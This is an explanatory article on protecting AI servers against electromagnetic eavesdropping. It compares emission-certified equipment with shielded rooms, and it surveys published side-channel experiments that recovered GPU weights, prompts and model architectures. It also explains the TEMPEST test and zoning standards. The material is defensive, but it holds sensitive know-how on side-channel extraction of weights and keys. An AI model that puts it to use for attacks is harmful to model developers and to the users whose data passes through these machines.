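# Emission-certified servers or shielded rooms: protecting AI hardware against electromagnetic eavesdropping

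## How servers leak information, and the two places to stop it

Compromising emanations are unintended signals from electronic equipment that reveal the information it is processing. They can travel as radio waves, small voltages on power and ground wires, sound, or light. Governments call the study and control of these signals TEMPEST, after the code word of a classified US programme. Since about 1960, NATO governments have bought computers built to secret emission limits for classified work.

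*Compromising emanations* (Kuhn, 2003), a Cambridge dissertation on eavesdropping, describes how German troops in the First World War listened to enemy field telephones. The telephones used a single wire and sent the return current through the earth, so spikes driven into the ground some way off could pick up the voltage. In 1960, British intelligence scientists who had failed to break the French cipher tapped the telex cable of the French embassy in London and found a faint second signal alongside the enciphered traffic. This signal had leaked from the cipher machine and carried the plaintext, so they no longer needed to break the cipher.

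The owner of a modern AI server can stop such a leak at the machine or at the enclosure around it. The first option is to buy equipment that has passed an official test against a low-emission standard such as NATO's SDIP-27. The second is to put ordinary commercial servers inside a shielded rack or room.

### Where the signals come from

Each time a transistor switches, it draws a short pulse of current. The current produces a magnetic field and, because it is changing, an electric field as well. Together the two fields carry energy away as a radio wave. A processor switches enormous numbers of transistors in step with its clock, and which ones switch depends on the data. The pulses are short, so their energy spreads over a wide band of frequencies.

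A chip is too small to be a good antenna at most of these frequencies. Memory buses, power leads and the cables between boards radiate better, and how well they do so depends on the path the current takes. If the current flows out along one wire and back along its neighbour, the two fields nearly cancel. If it flows the same way along both wires and returns through the chassis or the ground, the fields add up. Kuhn's formulas for estimating the field in each case show that, for a 30 cm cable with wires 1 mm apart carrying a 100 MHz signal, the same current produces a field nearly a thousand times as strong in the second case. A stray microampere can therefore radiate about as strongly as a milliampere of intended signal. Designers can predict the intended currents fairly well from circuit models, but they usually have to measure the stray ones, which is one reason an emission test applies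 to a particular build of a machine, including its cables.

Power converters leak differently. A typical converter in a server chops its input current hundreds of thousands of times a second, which produces a steady tone. When the chip's workload rises, it draws more current and the tone gets stronger, much as a voice varies the strength of an AM radio carrier. Clock signals can pick up the workload in the same way. These tones are among the strongest signals a computer gives off and travel among the farthest.

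The same currents also leave through the power cable and the ground connection. An eavesdropper on this conducted path needs only a sensitive receiver connected to the same wiring, not an antenna. Kuhn cites a study of four New York homes in which signals between 1 and 60 MHz lost on average about two-thirds of their voltage between outlets on the same circuit, and 99% between outlets on different circuits. The sample is small and data-centre wiring differs from home wiring, but the figures show why blocking radio waves alone is not enough.

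Most of what leaks is harmless. A hum can show an outsider that the servers are busy without disclosing what they are computing. The official 1988 US definition of compromising emanations, quoted in Loughry and Umphress's *Information Leakage from Optical Emanations* (2002), covers only signals that would disclose the information if intercepted and analysed. Kuhn adds the practical requirement that an attacker be able to separate the signal from background noise and decode it at a useful distance with compact, obtainable equipment.

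### Decibels and distance

The signal strengths involved span many powers of ten, so engineers state gains and losses in decibels (dB). A ratio of two powers is 10 × log₁₀(P₁/P₂) decibels. Power rises with the square of field strength, so the same ratio in terms of field strength is 20 × log₁₀(E₁/E₂) decibels. A loss, or attenuation, of 20 dB cuts power 100-fold and field strength 10-fold. A loss of 60 dB cuts power a million-fold and field strength a thousand-fold.

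Decibels are convenient because losses add. Suppose a server produces a field of 50 dBµV/m at one metre, meaning 50 dB above one microvolt per metre, or about 316 microvolts per metre. An antenna stands ten metres away behind a concrete wall. The distance reduces the field by 20 dB and the wall by about 7 dB, which leaves 23 dBµV/m at the antenna, or roughly 14 microvolts per metre.

The 20 dB for distance applies in the far field, where the wave has detached from its source. In open space, the wave's energy spreads over an ever larger sphere and field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so each tenfold increase in distance reduces field strength by 20 dB. Closer to the source, in the near field, much of the energy stays bound to the conductors. Parts of that field fall with the cube of distance, or by 60 dB for each tenfold increase.

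The near field of a small source extends to roughly a sixth of a wavelength. This is about half a metre at 100 MHz but nearly a hundred metres at 500 kHz, a frequency at which a power converter might switch. Everyone in the building is then in the converter's near field, where the radiated signal fades quickly with distance, but the conducted signal may travel further along the wiring.

Inside buildings, a signal can fade faster or more slowly with distance than it does in open space. Kuhn's 2005 paper, *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations*, cites a model for 900 MHz in which a tenfold increase in distance across an ordinary office floor weakens the signal by about 33 dB, because walls get in the way. Along a corridor, the same increase weakens it by only about 18 dB, less than in open space, because the walls guide the wave.

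Distance can decide whether an attack works. *Do Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks Threaten Electronic Polling Stations?* (2026) tested Brazilian voting machines and found that the risk to ballot secrecy depends strongly on how close the attacker can get. Brazil's electoral court considers an attack on recent models infeasible from more than half a metre away.

### The eavesdropper's chain

Whether an attack succeeds depends on a chain of factors: how strongly the source emits, what encloses it, how far away the antenna is, how noisy the surroundings are and how good the receiver is. Kuhn puts the chain into one formula for the attacker's signal-to-noise ratio:

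$$S/N = \frac{E \cdot G_a \cdot G_p}{a_d \cdot a_w \cdot E_n \cdot f_r}$$

Here $E$ is the field the machine emits at a reference distance, $G_a$ is the gain of the attacker's antenna and $G_p$ is the gain from signal processing. The terms that make eavesdropping harder are the loss from distance $a_d$, the loss in walls or other barriers $a_w$, the background noise $E_n$ and the noise the receiver adds, $f_r$. A similar formula for the conducted path replaces field strength with voltage, and the losses from distance and walls with the loss along the wiring, including any filters.

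Kuhn then reversed the calculation. He set the attacker's signal equal to the noise, a level at which text on a screen is unreadable, and worked out how strong a field a machine could be allowed to produce one metre away.

| Link in the chain | Kuhn's assumption | Contribution to the permitted field |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 30 m instead of 1 m | +30 dB |
| Building walls | A weak building, one or two walls | +5 dB |
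| Background noise | Quiet rural site, 50 MHz bandwidth | +27 dBµV/m |
| Receiver noise | A commercial TEMPEST receiver | +10 dB |
| Antenna | Six small directional antennas, about a metre across | −16 dB |
| Signal processing | Averaging 32 repeats of the signal | −15 dB |
| **Permitted field at 1 m** | | **41 dBµV/m** |

Ordinary computers may emit far more. The civilian limit for office equipment, CISPR 22 Class B, is meant to protect radio and television reception. In the VHF band, it allows a field 61 dB (about a thousand times) stronger than Kuhn's limit does. Kuhn concludes that under ideal conditions, a receiver kilometres away could pick up pulses from a machine that meets the civilian limit.

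An owner can close this gap by changing either of two terms in the formula. Certification lowers $E$. NIST, the US standards institute, defines TEMPEST-certified equipment as equipment certified to a level of NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92, the US laboratory test standard. A shielded room raises $a_w$ and leaves $E$ unchanged. For an antenna outside the room, reducing emissions by 60 dB has the same effect as adding 60 dB of shielding, so Kuhn judges a 60 dB room around ordinary office equipment adequate against an attacker 30 metres away. If the attacker can stand against the wall, which his calculation puts at about 30 cm from the source, the room needs another 40 dB of shielding to make up for the shorter distance. The total is 100 dB, the figure in NSA 94-106, the US specification for shielded enclosures.

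These numbers need care when applied to AI servers. Kuhn calculated them for video signals, which repeat the same picture 60 to 90 times a second, so an attacker can average the repeats to reduce noise. He expects his limits to cover most other radiated leaks above about 5 MHz, including those from system buses. But they don't cover low-frequency magnetic fields, and the fundamental switching frequencies of power converters are usually well below 5 MHz. Data-centre servers also commonly meet only the looser Class A civilian limit, in which case the wall has to provide more attenuation.

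### Why AI developers face the choice

For decades this was a concern for embassies, armies and their suppliers. It reached AI companies through *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by a US non-profit research organisation on how to keep models from being stolen. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and someone who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions. The report describes five security levels, each matched to a stronger class of attacker. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups. Security Level 5, or SL5, should plausibly stop most of the few operations that the most capable states give top priority.

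Level 4 requires weight storage to be protected against "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks". For example, there should be no untrusted devices in the same room, no view through a window, and no thin wall shared with an untrusted space. RAND says this level does not need the full protection of a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), the kind of room where the US government handles its most closely held intelligence.

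The wording at Level 5 is stronger but harder to turn into a specification. One item calls for advanced measures against side-channel attacks, which read data from physical traces such as timing, power use or radio emission. The detailed text applies these measures, including noise injection and time delays, to the protected system's external connections, so they do not replace a shield. Another item calls for protection equivalent to that required for Top Secret/SCI information and cites the US construction specifications for SCIFs, but does not require government accreditation. The case for certified equipment or shielded rooms rests mainly on this second item. Neither level sets a figure in decibels, and RAND offers the levels as benchmarks for judging security, not as a standard to certify against. RAND also says that nobody can achieve SL5 at present. The framework has still stayed in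 use, and RAND (2026) extends it to assets other than weights.

RAND's interviewees disagreed about how serious the threat is, and side-channel attacks were among the methods on which their views differed most. Many consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights this way, because the files are huge and the channel is slow. At a thousand bits a second, a rate chosen only for illustration, one terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to leak, and the largest models take up more than a terabyte. Researchers have tried to extract weights directly from the electromagnetic fields around a GPU, but getting all of them from a distance would probably take too long.

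Keys are a much better target than the weights themselves. Developers encrypt stored weights, and a typical key is 256 bits long. At the same thousand bits a second, a key would leak in about a quarter of a second, and even an attacker who had to observe every bit ten thousand times would finish within an hour. RAND describes attackers using side channels to extract a key that decrypts the weights, or one that lets them log in as someone with authorised access. It cites the extraction of decryption keys from outside a room with equipment costing $3,000, and Kuhn cites researchers who recovered secret parameters from an encryption module inside a closed server, using signals picked up five metres away. An attacker with a stolen key still needs the encrypted file or a way into the network, but the key defeats the protection that the other defences rely on. Keys also pass through ordinary processors,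 network cards and security modules, so the problem extends beyond the GPU.

Malicious software can worsen the leakage by turning components into deliberate transmitters. RAND lists demonstrations in which a disk cable sent data by radio at 6 GHz and a memory bus produced a Wi-Fi signal. Such software can control when it transmits and repeat the signal many times, so an emission test of the machine in normal operation may reveal little about this threat. A shield weakens both deliberate and accidental signals, provided it works at their frequencies.

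An operator who wants to meet Level 5 therefore has to make up the missing decibels, either by buying servers certified for low emissions or by putting commercial ones behind a shield. Both options put metal and filters around machines that also have to shed a great deal of heat, since a single AI accelerator can now draw a kilowatt or more. The operator has to decide which option to use, and whether either can be cooled, paid for and kept in working order.

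## What has been measured from GPUs

Nearly all the published experiments on AI hardware have used single boards or consumer graphics cards. Researchers have recovered individual weights with a probe almost touching the chip. They have also worked out how a model's layers are arranged from several metres away, but not its weights. The only data-centre accelerator in this literature is Nvidia's H200. A sensor on its power cable revealed what kind of work the chip was doing.

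### Weights, from beside the chip

Researchers recover weights with a method borrowed from attacks on encryption chips. A neural network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the product to a running sum. Storing the new sum flips some bits in the chip, and flipping more bits takes slightly more current. Someone who knows the inputs can predict how the current would vary for each value the weight might have, then keep the value whose prediction best fits the recordings. A single weight has a tiny effect compared with everything else the chip is doing, so the method takes a very large number of recordings, called traces.

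Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, were the first to recover weights from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions. Their main target was the Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia board for devices such as cameras and robots. They removed the heatsink, cooled the chip with a fan and held a probe between two capacitors in the board's power circuit. Ten days of recording let them recover 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image-recognition network. No parameter needed more than 20 million traces, and some needed far fewer. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, they recovered 316 weights from one layer with a day of recording and at most 3 million traces.

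The team already had the network's architecture and inputs, and had used an identical board to learn how Nvidia's software orders the arithmetic. The full network also has millions of parameters. Each takes about six minutes to compute once the traces are ready, so one machine would need more than eleven years to compute a million. But the work is easy to divide among many machines, and the team thinks a well-funded company or state could manage it.

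Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, needed far fewer traces. They again used an Orin Nano, with the probe at the exposed chip, but attacked its Tensor Cores, which do most of the matrix arithmetic in modern AI models. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, and many threads in a group use the same weight at the same moment. By modelling the group's combined current instead of one thread's, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network, using roughly 100,000 to 300,000 traces per weight. They knew the network's architecture and chose its inputs.

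Even so, a complete model may be much harder to extract than these numbers suggest. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the two earlier attacks, simulated an attacker who sees the leakage without noise (*ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, 2026). This attacker needed fewer than ten traces to recover a key from AES, the standard cipher, which supports the view that keys are easier targets than weights. A working copy of an eight-layer image network took 5,000 traces and one of an 11-layer network took 20,000, while 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer network. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million traces.

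They give two main reasons. The first is that an attacker can tell one guess from another more easily when the values being processed vary. Ciphers keep their values varying by scrambling the data, while a neural network discards detail as it goes, so the values in its deeper layers vary less. The second reason is rounding. In the 16-bit format they studied, the next number after 8 is 8.0078125, so if the running sum is 8 and the next product is 0.003, the sum stays at 8. Many other values of the weight would also leave it at 8, and an attacker cannot tell them apart from traces of that step, however many are collected.

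These results come from simulations of image networks and assume one family of attacks, so a better method could need fewer traces. A thief may also accept an approximate copy, which takes far fewer traces than an exact one. But the number of traces grew exponentially with the number of layers, and large language models have many more layers than the networks studied.

### Prompts and answers

A user's text may pass through a chip only once, so an attacker can't average measurements of it over millions of runs. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) took the repeated measurements in advance. They ran a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on a Raspberry Pi 5 and placed a probe on the underside of the board, directly behind the processor. They recorded 120,750 traces of the model producing 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression",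 and trained software on most of them. Given a new trace, the software picked the right word 97.2% of the time.

A second method covered the model's full vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (words and word fragments). For words absent from the training recordings, the right token was among the method's top 100 candidates 67% of the time. The team also recovered the general meaning of prompts, though not their exact wording.

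An attacker would need to know the model and have a reference device of the same kind to make the training recordings. The attack was also easier in the laboratory because the sensitive word always came second in the reply, the processor ran at a fixed speed, and a trigger signal, which a real attacker would not have, marked when to record. The Raspberry Pi ran the model on an ordinary processor and answered one request at a time, whereas a GPU server usually handles many users' requests together. The study still matters for shielding because the attacker does most of the recording elsewhere and may need very little from the victim.

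### From across the room

In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues worked out network architectures from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable, using a sensor that has to be close to the card. Another early attack worked from several metres away and, according to the survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), inferred the number, types and sizes of a network's layers. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (February 2026), Xiao, Feng and colleagues also worked at a distance, using an antenna and a receiver that fit in a backpack.

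Researchers tested five consumer Nvidia cards, from the RTX 3060 to the RTX 4060 Ti. Each layer of a neural network uses the card's memory in its own pattern, which changes the strength of the gigahertz signals the card gives off. From about 0.12 seconds of signal per run, the team's software identified the type of layer with 97.6% accuracy and settings such as layer size with 94.0% accuracy. None of the 260 test networks were in its training data. In tests on one card, accuracy for layer type was at least 86.7% at five metres but fell to 42.3% at seven. A concrete wall reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

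The team needed no prior knowledge of the target network, but it had to train on recordings of other networks, preferably from the same model of card. When it trained on one generation of cards and tested on another, layer accuracy averaged 70.5%. The method reveals a network's design but not its weights.

Only Horvath and colleagues, in *Kraken*, have tried to recover a language model's weights from a distance. They ran Llama 3.2 1B on an RTX 4090 and put an antenna one metre away, behind glass. Assuming they already knew the first seven weights in a row, they tried to find the eighth in each of three parts of the model. With 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates. They call the attack "not yet practical" and say that metal shielding would solve the far-field problem.

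The 2 million traces came from 4,000 inputs, each repeated 500 times. Averaging 500 repeats improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 27 dB, compared with the 15 dB that Kuhn allowed for 32 repeats of a video picture. An owner who sets a shielding target from Kuhn's table should therefore allow for an attacker who averages more repeats, at least if that attacker can make the server repeat a calculation.

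### The data-centre accelerator

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, studied how an inspector could check what a chip is doing without trusting its owner. They clamped a current sensor around the supply cable of a single H200 NVL and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Software trained on labelled examples could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not seen.

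Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from an H200 NVL GPU running a small language model. His software, fitted only to data from the permitted work, flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. He did not try to recover weights, text or keys.

Most of the useful signal in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings was below 20 kHz, far below the radio frequencies in the other experiments. It travels along the power wiring, so filters are the main way to stop it. Walls are a weaker defence at these frequencies. In *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, Xiao, Feng and Han (2026) used software on the machine to vary a GPU's magnetic field and could read the signal outside a Faraday cage, though their range was at most 35 cm.

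| Experiment | Device | Sensor | Recordings | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano | Beside the chip, heatsink off | Up to 20 million | 9,564 parameters |
| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano | At the bare chip | 100,000 to 300,000 per weight | 288 weights |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 (no GPU used) | Under the board | 120,750 | Output words, gist of prompts |
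| Gargiulo and Kulp | H200 NVL | On the supply cable | 930 | Type of work |
| Kimpson | H200 NVL | On the supply cable | 23.4 hours | Undeclared training |
| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken* | RTX 4090 | 1 m away, behind glass | 2 million | Partial evidence about single weights |
| Xiao and colleagues | Five RTX cards | Up to 6 m away | About 0.12 seconds per run | Model architecture |

No one appears to have published measurements of the radio emissions of an H200 or a similar accelerator, or of a complete AI server or rack, though government laboratories may have unreleased ones. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), warns that new kinds of AI hardware reach the market before anyone fully understands what they leak. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers the power supplied to a whole facility, but its data come from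 a model, "not from a measured multi-GPU facility".

This gap is hard to fill by extrapolating from smaller devices. A data-centre accelerator draws far more current than a Jetson, which could strengthen the signal. But it has many more processing units working at once, inside a metal chassis and under a large heatsink or cold plate. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues did not test an attack on a large GPU, but they expect that one would work, though it might need several probes to cover the processing units.

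### Many machines at once

A data centre also has thousands of accelerators. Suppose that N of them each produce a field of the same strength at the antenna. If their signals are unrelated, their powers add on average, and the total is N times the power of one accelerator, an increase of 10 × log₁₀(N) dB. If all the peaks arrive together, the fields add instead, and the total is N² times the power of one accelerator, an increase of 20 × log₁₀(N) dB. The two increases are 9 and 18 dB for a server with eight accelerators, and 30 and 60 dB for 1,000 accelerators.

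Gigahertz signals from different machines will rarely line up. The 4090's clock signal has a wavelength of about 12 cm, so even machines with identical clocks would be out of phase at the antenna because they stand at different distances from it. At 20 kHz the wavelength is 15 km, so distances within a building hardly matter, and whether the signals line up depends on whether the machines do the same thing at the same time.

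In a large training run, the accelerators' power use often rises and falls together, because each one computes its share of a step and then exchanges results with the others before starting the next. Each step ends with an update of the weights, which Gargiulo and Kulp found to be the most recognisable part of training because the chip's power dips. If steps last about a second, delays of a few milliseconds between machines barely blur this rhythm, but they would scramble a 20 kHz signal, which completes a cycle in 50 microseconds. Only the slowest signals therefore come close to the full 60 dB. An outsider can use these signals to tell that a training run is under way and how long its steps take. The data differ from machine to machine, so the signals they produce do not add up in the same way.

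Machines that answer separate users' requests are more likely to mask one another. If the main noise in a recording is the target machine's own unrelated activity, 999 similar neighbours at the same distance would raise the noise by about 30 dB. An attacker would then need about 1,000 times as many traces, or 2 billion rather than *Kraken*'s 2 million.

An owner can't rely on this protection, because an attacker may be able to get closer to one machine than to the others. When Xiao and colleagues placed a busy Wi-Fi access point one metre from their target, layer accuracy fell from 97.1% to 88.4%, but with the access point at two metres it was 96.6%. They also suggest using several antennas to separate the signals of different GPUs, although they have not tried it. A sensor on one machine's supply cable would pick up little from neighbouring machines.

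Parallel work inside a chip may not hide much either. In the *BarraCUDA* experiments, Horvath and colleagues had the Orin Nano process 16 images at a time instead of one, using 14 times as many threads. The number of traces they needed rose only from about 300,000 to 500,000, because a small GPU can run only a few threads at any instant.

Shielding for one machine's secrets therefore has to work as if that machine were running alone. Hiding the rhythm of a synchronised training run takes more suppression, and at low frequencies 1,000 machines could need up to 60 dB more than one. Certified servers do not guarantee this, because an emission certificate covers a single product, not the combined signal of a full hall.

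## How equipment is tested and certified

Governments certify a low-emission computer by testing one unit thoroughly and then checking that later units match it. Most of the rules are secret. The fullest public account is *Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Requirements, Electromagnetics* (1992), a US standard from the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence agency. The standard is better known as NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92. In 1999, the NSA responded to a request for 22 TEMPEST documents by releasing parts of two, including this standard with about half of its 172 pages blacked out.

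### From test plan to certificate

The test laboratory starts by writing a plan. In TEMPEST terms, a RED signal carries secret information in readable form, and a BLACK line should carry none. The plan lists every RED signal in the machine, with its source and speed, and every cable that enters or leaves. It also names parts that could pick up the data by accident, such as a clock that several circuits share. A sample plan in the standard treats traffic between processor and memory as one source and printer data as another. A plan for an AI server would have to add the memory on each accelerator and the links between accelerators.

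The planners then choose test messages that put the machine through all the conditions it will meet in use and that are easy to recognise in a recording. Under NSA (1992), approval does not cover modes or configurations that the planners left out, unless they justified the omission.

Background signals in the test room must be weaker than the emission limits, so laboratories usually test equipment in a shielded room and keep the instruments outside it. Certification therefore also depends on shielding, but only at the laboratory. The agency sponsoring the test must approve the room and the instruments, and under NSA's *NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92* (1992) each approval normally lasts three years. The machine stands on a copper or brass plate joined to the room's wall, and its cables run as they would in a real installation.

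While the machine processes the test messages, staff move an antenna around it to find where the emissions are strongest. If no spot stands out, they pick likely ones, such as cable entries, doors, and air intakes and exhausts. They then measure the electric and magnetic fields one metre from the machine. To check whether an emission follows the data, they compare it with a copy of the RED signal taken from the machine. An emission that changes in step with the RED signal is a correlated emanation. When they find one, they adjust the receiver's bandwidth until the signal is as clear as possible.

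Testers make similar measurements on power cables and on BLACK signal, control and clock lines. NSA blacked out the frequencies for these tests, so it is unclear whether the tests cover everything below 20 kHz, where Gargiulo and Kulp found most of the useful signal on an H200's supply cable. One released detail suggests that they cover at least part of that range. NSA wants the test room's own power supply to be no noisier than the Level I limits at test frequencies above 9 kHz in the United States (150 times the mains frequency).

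In its report, the laboratory plots its measurements against the limits, with at least three measurements for every tenfold range of frequency. It also lists the parts that suppress emissions and any installation details the machine needs to pass. The NSA accepts measurement errors of up to 2 dB at frequencies below 1 GHz and 4 dB above, so a machine that passes by 1 dB might fail in another laboratory.

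The final decision belongs to a government authority. Under NSA's Certified TEMPEST Products Program, described in an archived version of its certified products list, a company first had to get its manufacturing process, product proposal and test plan approved. It then tested a production unit and submitted the report, a list of the features that keep emissions low and a record of the exact configuration. NSA did not certify prototypes, according to its *TEMPEST Level I* list. NSA's own engineers took an active part in the program, whereas an earlier scheme had relied almost entirely on private specialists to decide whether a product complied.

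Manufacturers then have to show that later units match the one that passed. Under the Council of the European Union's *Information Assurance Security Guidelines on Accreditation of EU TEMPEST Companies* (2012), they give each unit a shortened version of the test. Engineers identify the category in which the prototype came closest to failing and usually repeat the radiated test for it. They keep the results while the equipment is in service. Germany's national TEMPEST authority, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), clears a computer for classified work only after a short test of that individual machine.

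### How this differs from an interference test

Whether an emission carries information matters a great deal in a TEMPEST test, but not in an ordinary interference test, where the laboratory compares the strength of every emission with a limit.

Suppose a server gives off a strong, steady clock tone and a much weaker signal that follows the traffic on its memory bus. An interference laboratory might fail the server for the tone and would ignore the weaker signal. A TEMPEST laboratory might fail it for the weaker signal. That laboratory might accept the tone if the data do not alter the tone and the government agrees with the laboratory's analysis.

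TEMPEST laboratories can also measure all emissions without first looking for correlation, which is simpler. If every emission is below the TEMPEST limit, they don't have to identify any of them. This method is much like an interference test with a different limit.

A certified machine may still leak information. Testers record a correlated signal even when it is below the limit, but they do not have to determine whether it reveals anything unless the sponsoring agency asks. Certification therefore limits how strong a leak can be, and whether that limit is low enough depends on the attacker. The limits are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they account for as much averaging as Horvath and colleagues used in *Kraken*.

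NSA also blacked out the maximum data rates its standard covers. Links inside a modern AI server carry many billions of bits a second, and the standard, which dates from 1992, may not have been designed for such speeds. NATO's standard is more recent. NATO's *Technical and Implementation Directive on Introducing Secure Systems and Solutions* (2021) cites edition SDIP-27/2, from May 2016.

### Levels and distances

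SDIP-27 has three levels, which unclassified descriptions usually explain by how close an attacker can get: about one metre for Level A, 20 metres for Level B and 100 metres for Level C. A machine is allowed to emit more if attackers must stay further away.

The distances give a rough idea of how far apart the levels are, if the aim is to keep the field at the attacker's antenna the same. In the far field, the signal weakens by 20 × log₁₀(20), or 26 dB, between 1 and 20 metres, and by a further 20 × log₁₀(5), or 14 dB, between 20 and 100 metres. A Level B machine could then produce a field 20 times as strong as a Level A machine, and a Level C machine could produce a field 100 times as strong as a Level A machine.

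| NATO and EU level | US level of the same rank | Attacker distance usually quoted for NATO | Extra emission inferred from distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | I | 1 m | None |
| B | II | 20 m | 26 dB |
| C | III | 100 m | 40 dB |

The last column is inferred, because the actual limits are classified. The Council of the European Union lists SDIP-27/1, the edition before the current one, as NATO CONFIDENTIAL, and NSA blacked out every page of limits in its own standard. The real gaps may also vary with frequency. At 1 MHz, the near field of a small source extends to nearly 50 metres, and the field components that fall with the cube of distance would weaken by 78 dB between 1 and 20 metres.

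The US levels differ in coverage as well as strictness. NSA says Level I equipment gives acceptable protection against both radiated and conducted leaks. For Levels II and III, NSA mentions only protection against radiated leaks, and only when the equipment is in a suitably protected environment. The standard's list of contents fits this description, with eight tables of limits for Level I, three for Level II and one for Level III. NIST describes the levels more simply, as the highest, moderate and least containment of classified signals.

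This distinction matters for AI servers because the published measurements from a data-centre accelerator all come from its supply cable. An owner who bought Level II or III equipment would need to protect the power line separately, for example with a filter where the cable leaves the room.

The EU's counterpart to SDIP-27 is IASG 7-03, which also has Levels A, B and C. It was still unfinished in 2012, and the Council allowed the test methods and limits in SDIP-27/1 to be used as a reference in the meantime. *TEMPEST standards and guides* (Alcaras and Gaeng, 2024) describes French, NATO and European standards for testing equipment, zoning buildings and installing machines.

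Levels of the same rank in different standards may not be interchangeable. The vendor list in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Canadian Industrial TEMPEST Program* includes certificates issued under SDIP-27/2 Level A, NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92 and CID/09/15A. Buyers should check which standard a certificate was issued under, because only people with access to the classified limits can tell how closely the standards agree.

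### Matching a machine to a room

Zoning sets rules for where a machine may be used, since one that leaks too much for an office beside a public street may be acceptable in the middle of a large military base. NATO's zoning procedures, SDIP-28, are restricted, but Germany's BSI publishes an outline of the German system in *The National Zoning Model of Emission Security*.

BSI rates a location by its equivalent free-space attenuation, which expresses distance and shielding together as a single distance. Suppose a server stands 30 metres from the edge of the area its owner controls, and a metal-lined wall between them weakens signals by 20 dB. A tenfold increase in distance also weakens signals by 20 dB, so the location counts as 300 metres from the edge. BSI says that only metal shields efficiently and that ordinary brick, concrete, glass or wood is not a significant obstacle. This is consistent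 with the result that Xiao and colleagues got through a concrete wall.

The resulting zone determines the equipment. The minimum requirements in BSI's *Availability of shielded devices* are:

| Zone of the location | Equivalent distance | Device for information up to SECRET | Device for information up to CONFIDENTIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 20 m | Level A | Zone 1 |
| 1 | 20 to 100 m | Zone 1 | Zone 2 |
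| 2 | 100 to 1,000 m | Zone 2 | Zone 3 |
| 3 | More than 1,000 m | Zone 3 | Zone 3 |

A lower zone number means that an attacker can get closer. Confusingly, "zone" can refer to a location or a device. BSI's *Glossary* defines a "Zone 1 device" as one approved for use in Zones 1 to 3. Some vendors also treat "Level B" and "Zone 1" as synonyms, probably because both are associated with distances from 20 metres. The Council of the European Union lists them separately, with Levels A, B and C under its test standard, IASG 7-03, and Equipment Zones 1 and 2 under its zoning procedures, IASG 7-02. A buyer who needs Level B should therefore ask the national authority before accepting a Zone 1 certificate.

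If the owner controls less than eight metres around the machine in any direction, Germany's BSI treats the site as high-risk and decides case by case, according to its *Division of buildings and properties into zones*. Level A equipment is therefore not automatically acceptable with an attacker on the other side of a thin wall, despite its one-metre figure.

Metal pipes and cables can invalidate the distance calculation, because a signal can cross from a machine onto a power cable, air duct or cooling pipe and travel along it with very little loss. BSI therefore requires the owner to have sole control of these services throughout the controlled area. An AI data centre in a shared building, with common power and cooling, would probably fail this condition. In that case, BSI lets the owner either use Level A devices, subject to minimum distances and installation rules, or put Zone 1, 2 or 3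 devices inside a shielded enclosure with filters on every outgoing line.

If an enclosure provides the equivalent of at least 1,000 metres of open space, BSI classes the location as Zone 3, whose limits many unmodified commercial devices already meet. BSI still requires a short test of each device before it processes classified information, so a German agency cannot avoid equipment testing by choosing a shielded room. A private AI company that handles no classified information could skip this test.

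Kuhn's calculation is more cautious than BSI's rule. The difference between 1 and 1,000 metres is 60 dB of signal loss. Kuhn also arrived at 60 dB, but for the room alone, with the attacker another 30 metres away. Together, the room and the distance give about 90 dB, equivalent to about 30 kilometres of open space. Part of the gap may arise because Kuhn assumes a very quiet site and a machine that emits as much as the civilian limit allows, whereas BSI checks each device against a BSI limit. An AI company that skips the device test therefore has a reason to add more shielding than the German rule implies.

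### What a certificate covers

NSA limited its certification to a specific product, manufacturer and configuration. It warned buyers that a similar product from another company, or other equipment connected to a certified machine, might not meet the standard. BSI approves a computer, monitor, keyboard and mouse as one set and records every component, including the cables.

A new card or a different cable can give stray currents a path that did not exist during the test. For the same reason, NSA does not use its standard to qualify a power supply or other component by itself. It calls such a test "meaningless from a TEMPEST standpoint".

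BSI's guideline TL 03305 spells out what happens when an owner or supplier alters an approved computer:

| Change | Consequence in Germany |
|---|---|
| Replace a part with one on the approved component list | Short test |
| Replace a part with a newer or different model | New product, which needs a full approval |
| Add a network card or another monitor | The approval lapses |
| Remove a card | Seal the opening, then a short test |
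| Combine parts from several approved computers | New product, which needs a full approval |
| Find a loose seal or ferrite before delivery | The supplier must not deliver the unit as tested |

Power supplies and cables come under the same rules as other components. If a server's power supply fails, the owner can fit another of the listed type and have the server briefly tested. If that type is no longer made, a server fitted with a different one counts as a new product, even if the new supply is better. An operator moving to the next generation of accelerators would need a full new approval.

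The Council of the European Union similarly requires a completely new evaluation after any modification to certified equipment. It advises national authorities to track components very closely in Level A equipment but only lightly in zoned equipment.

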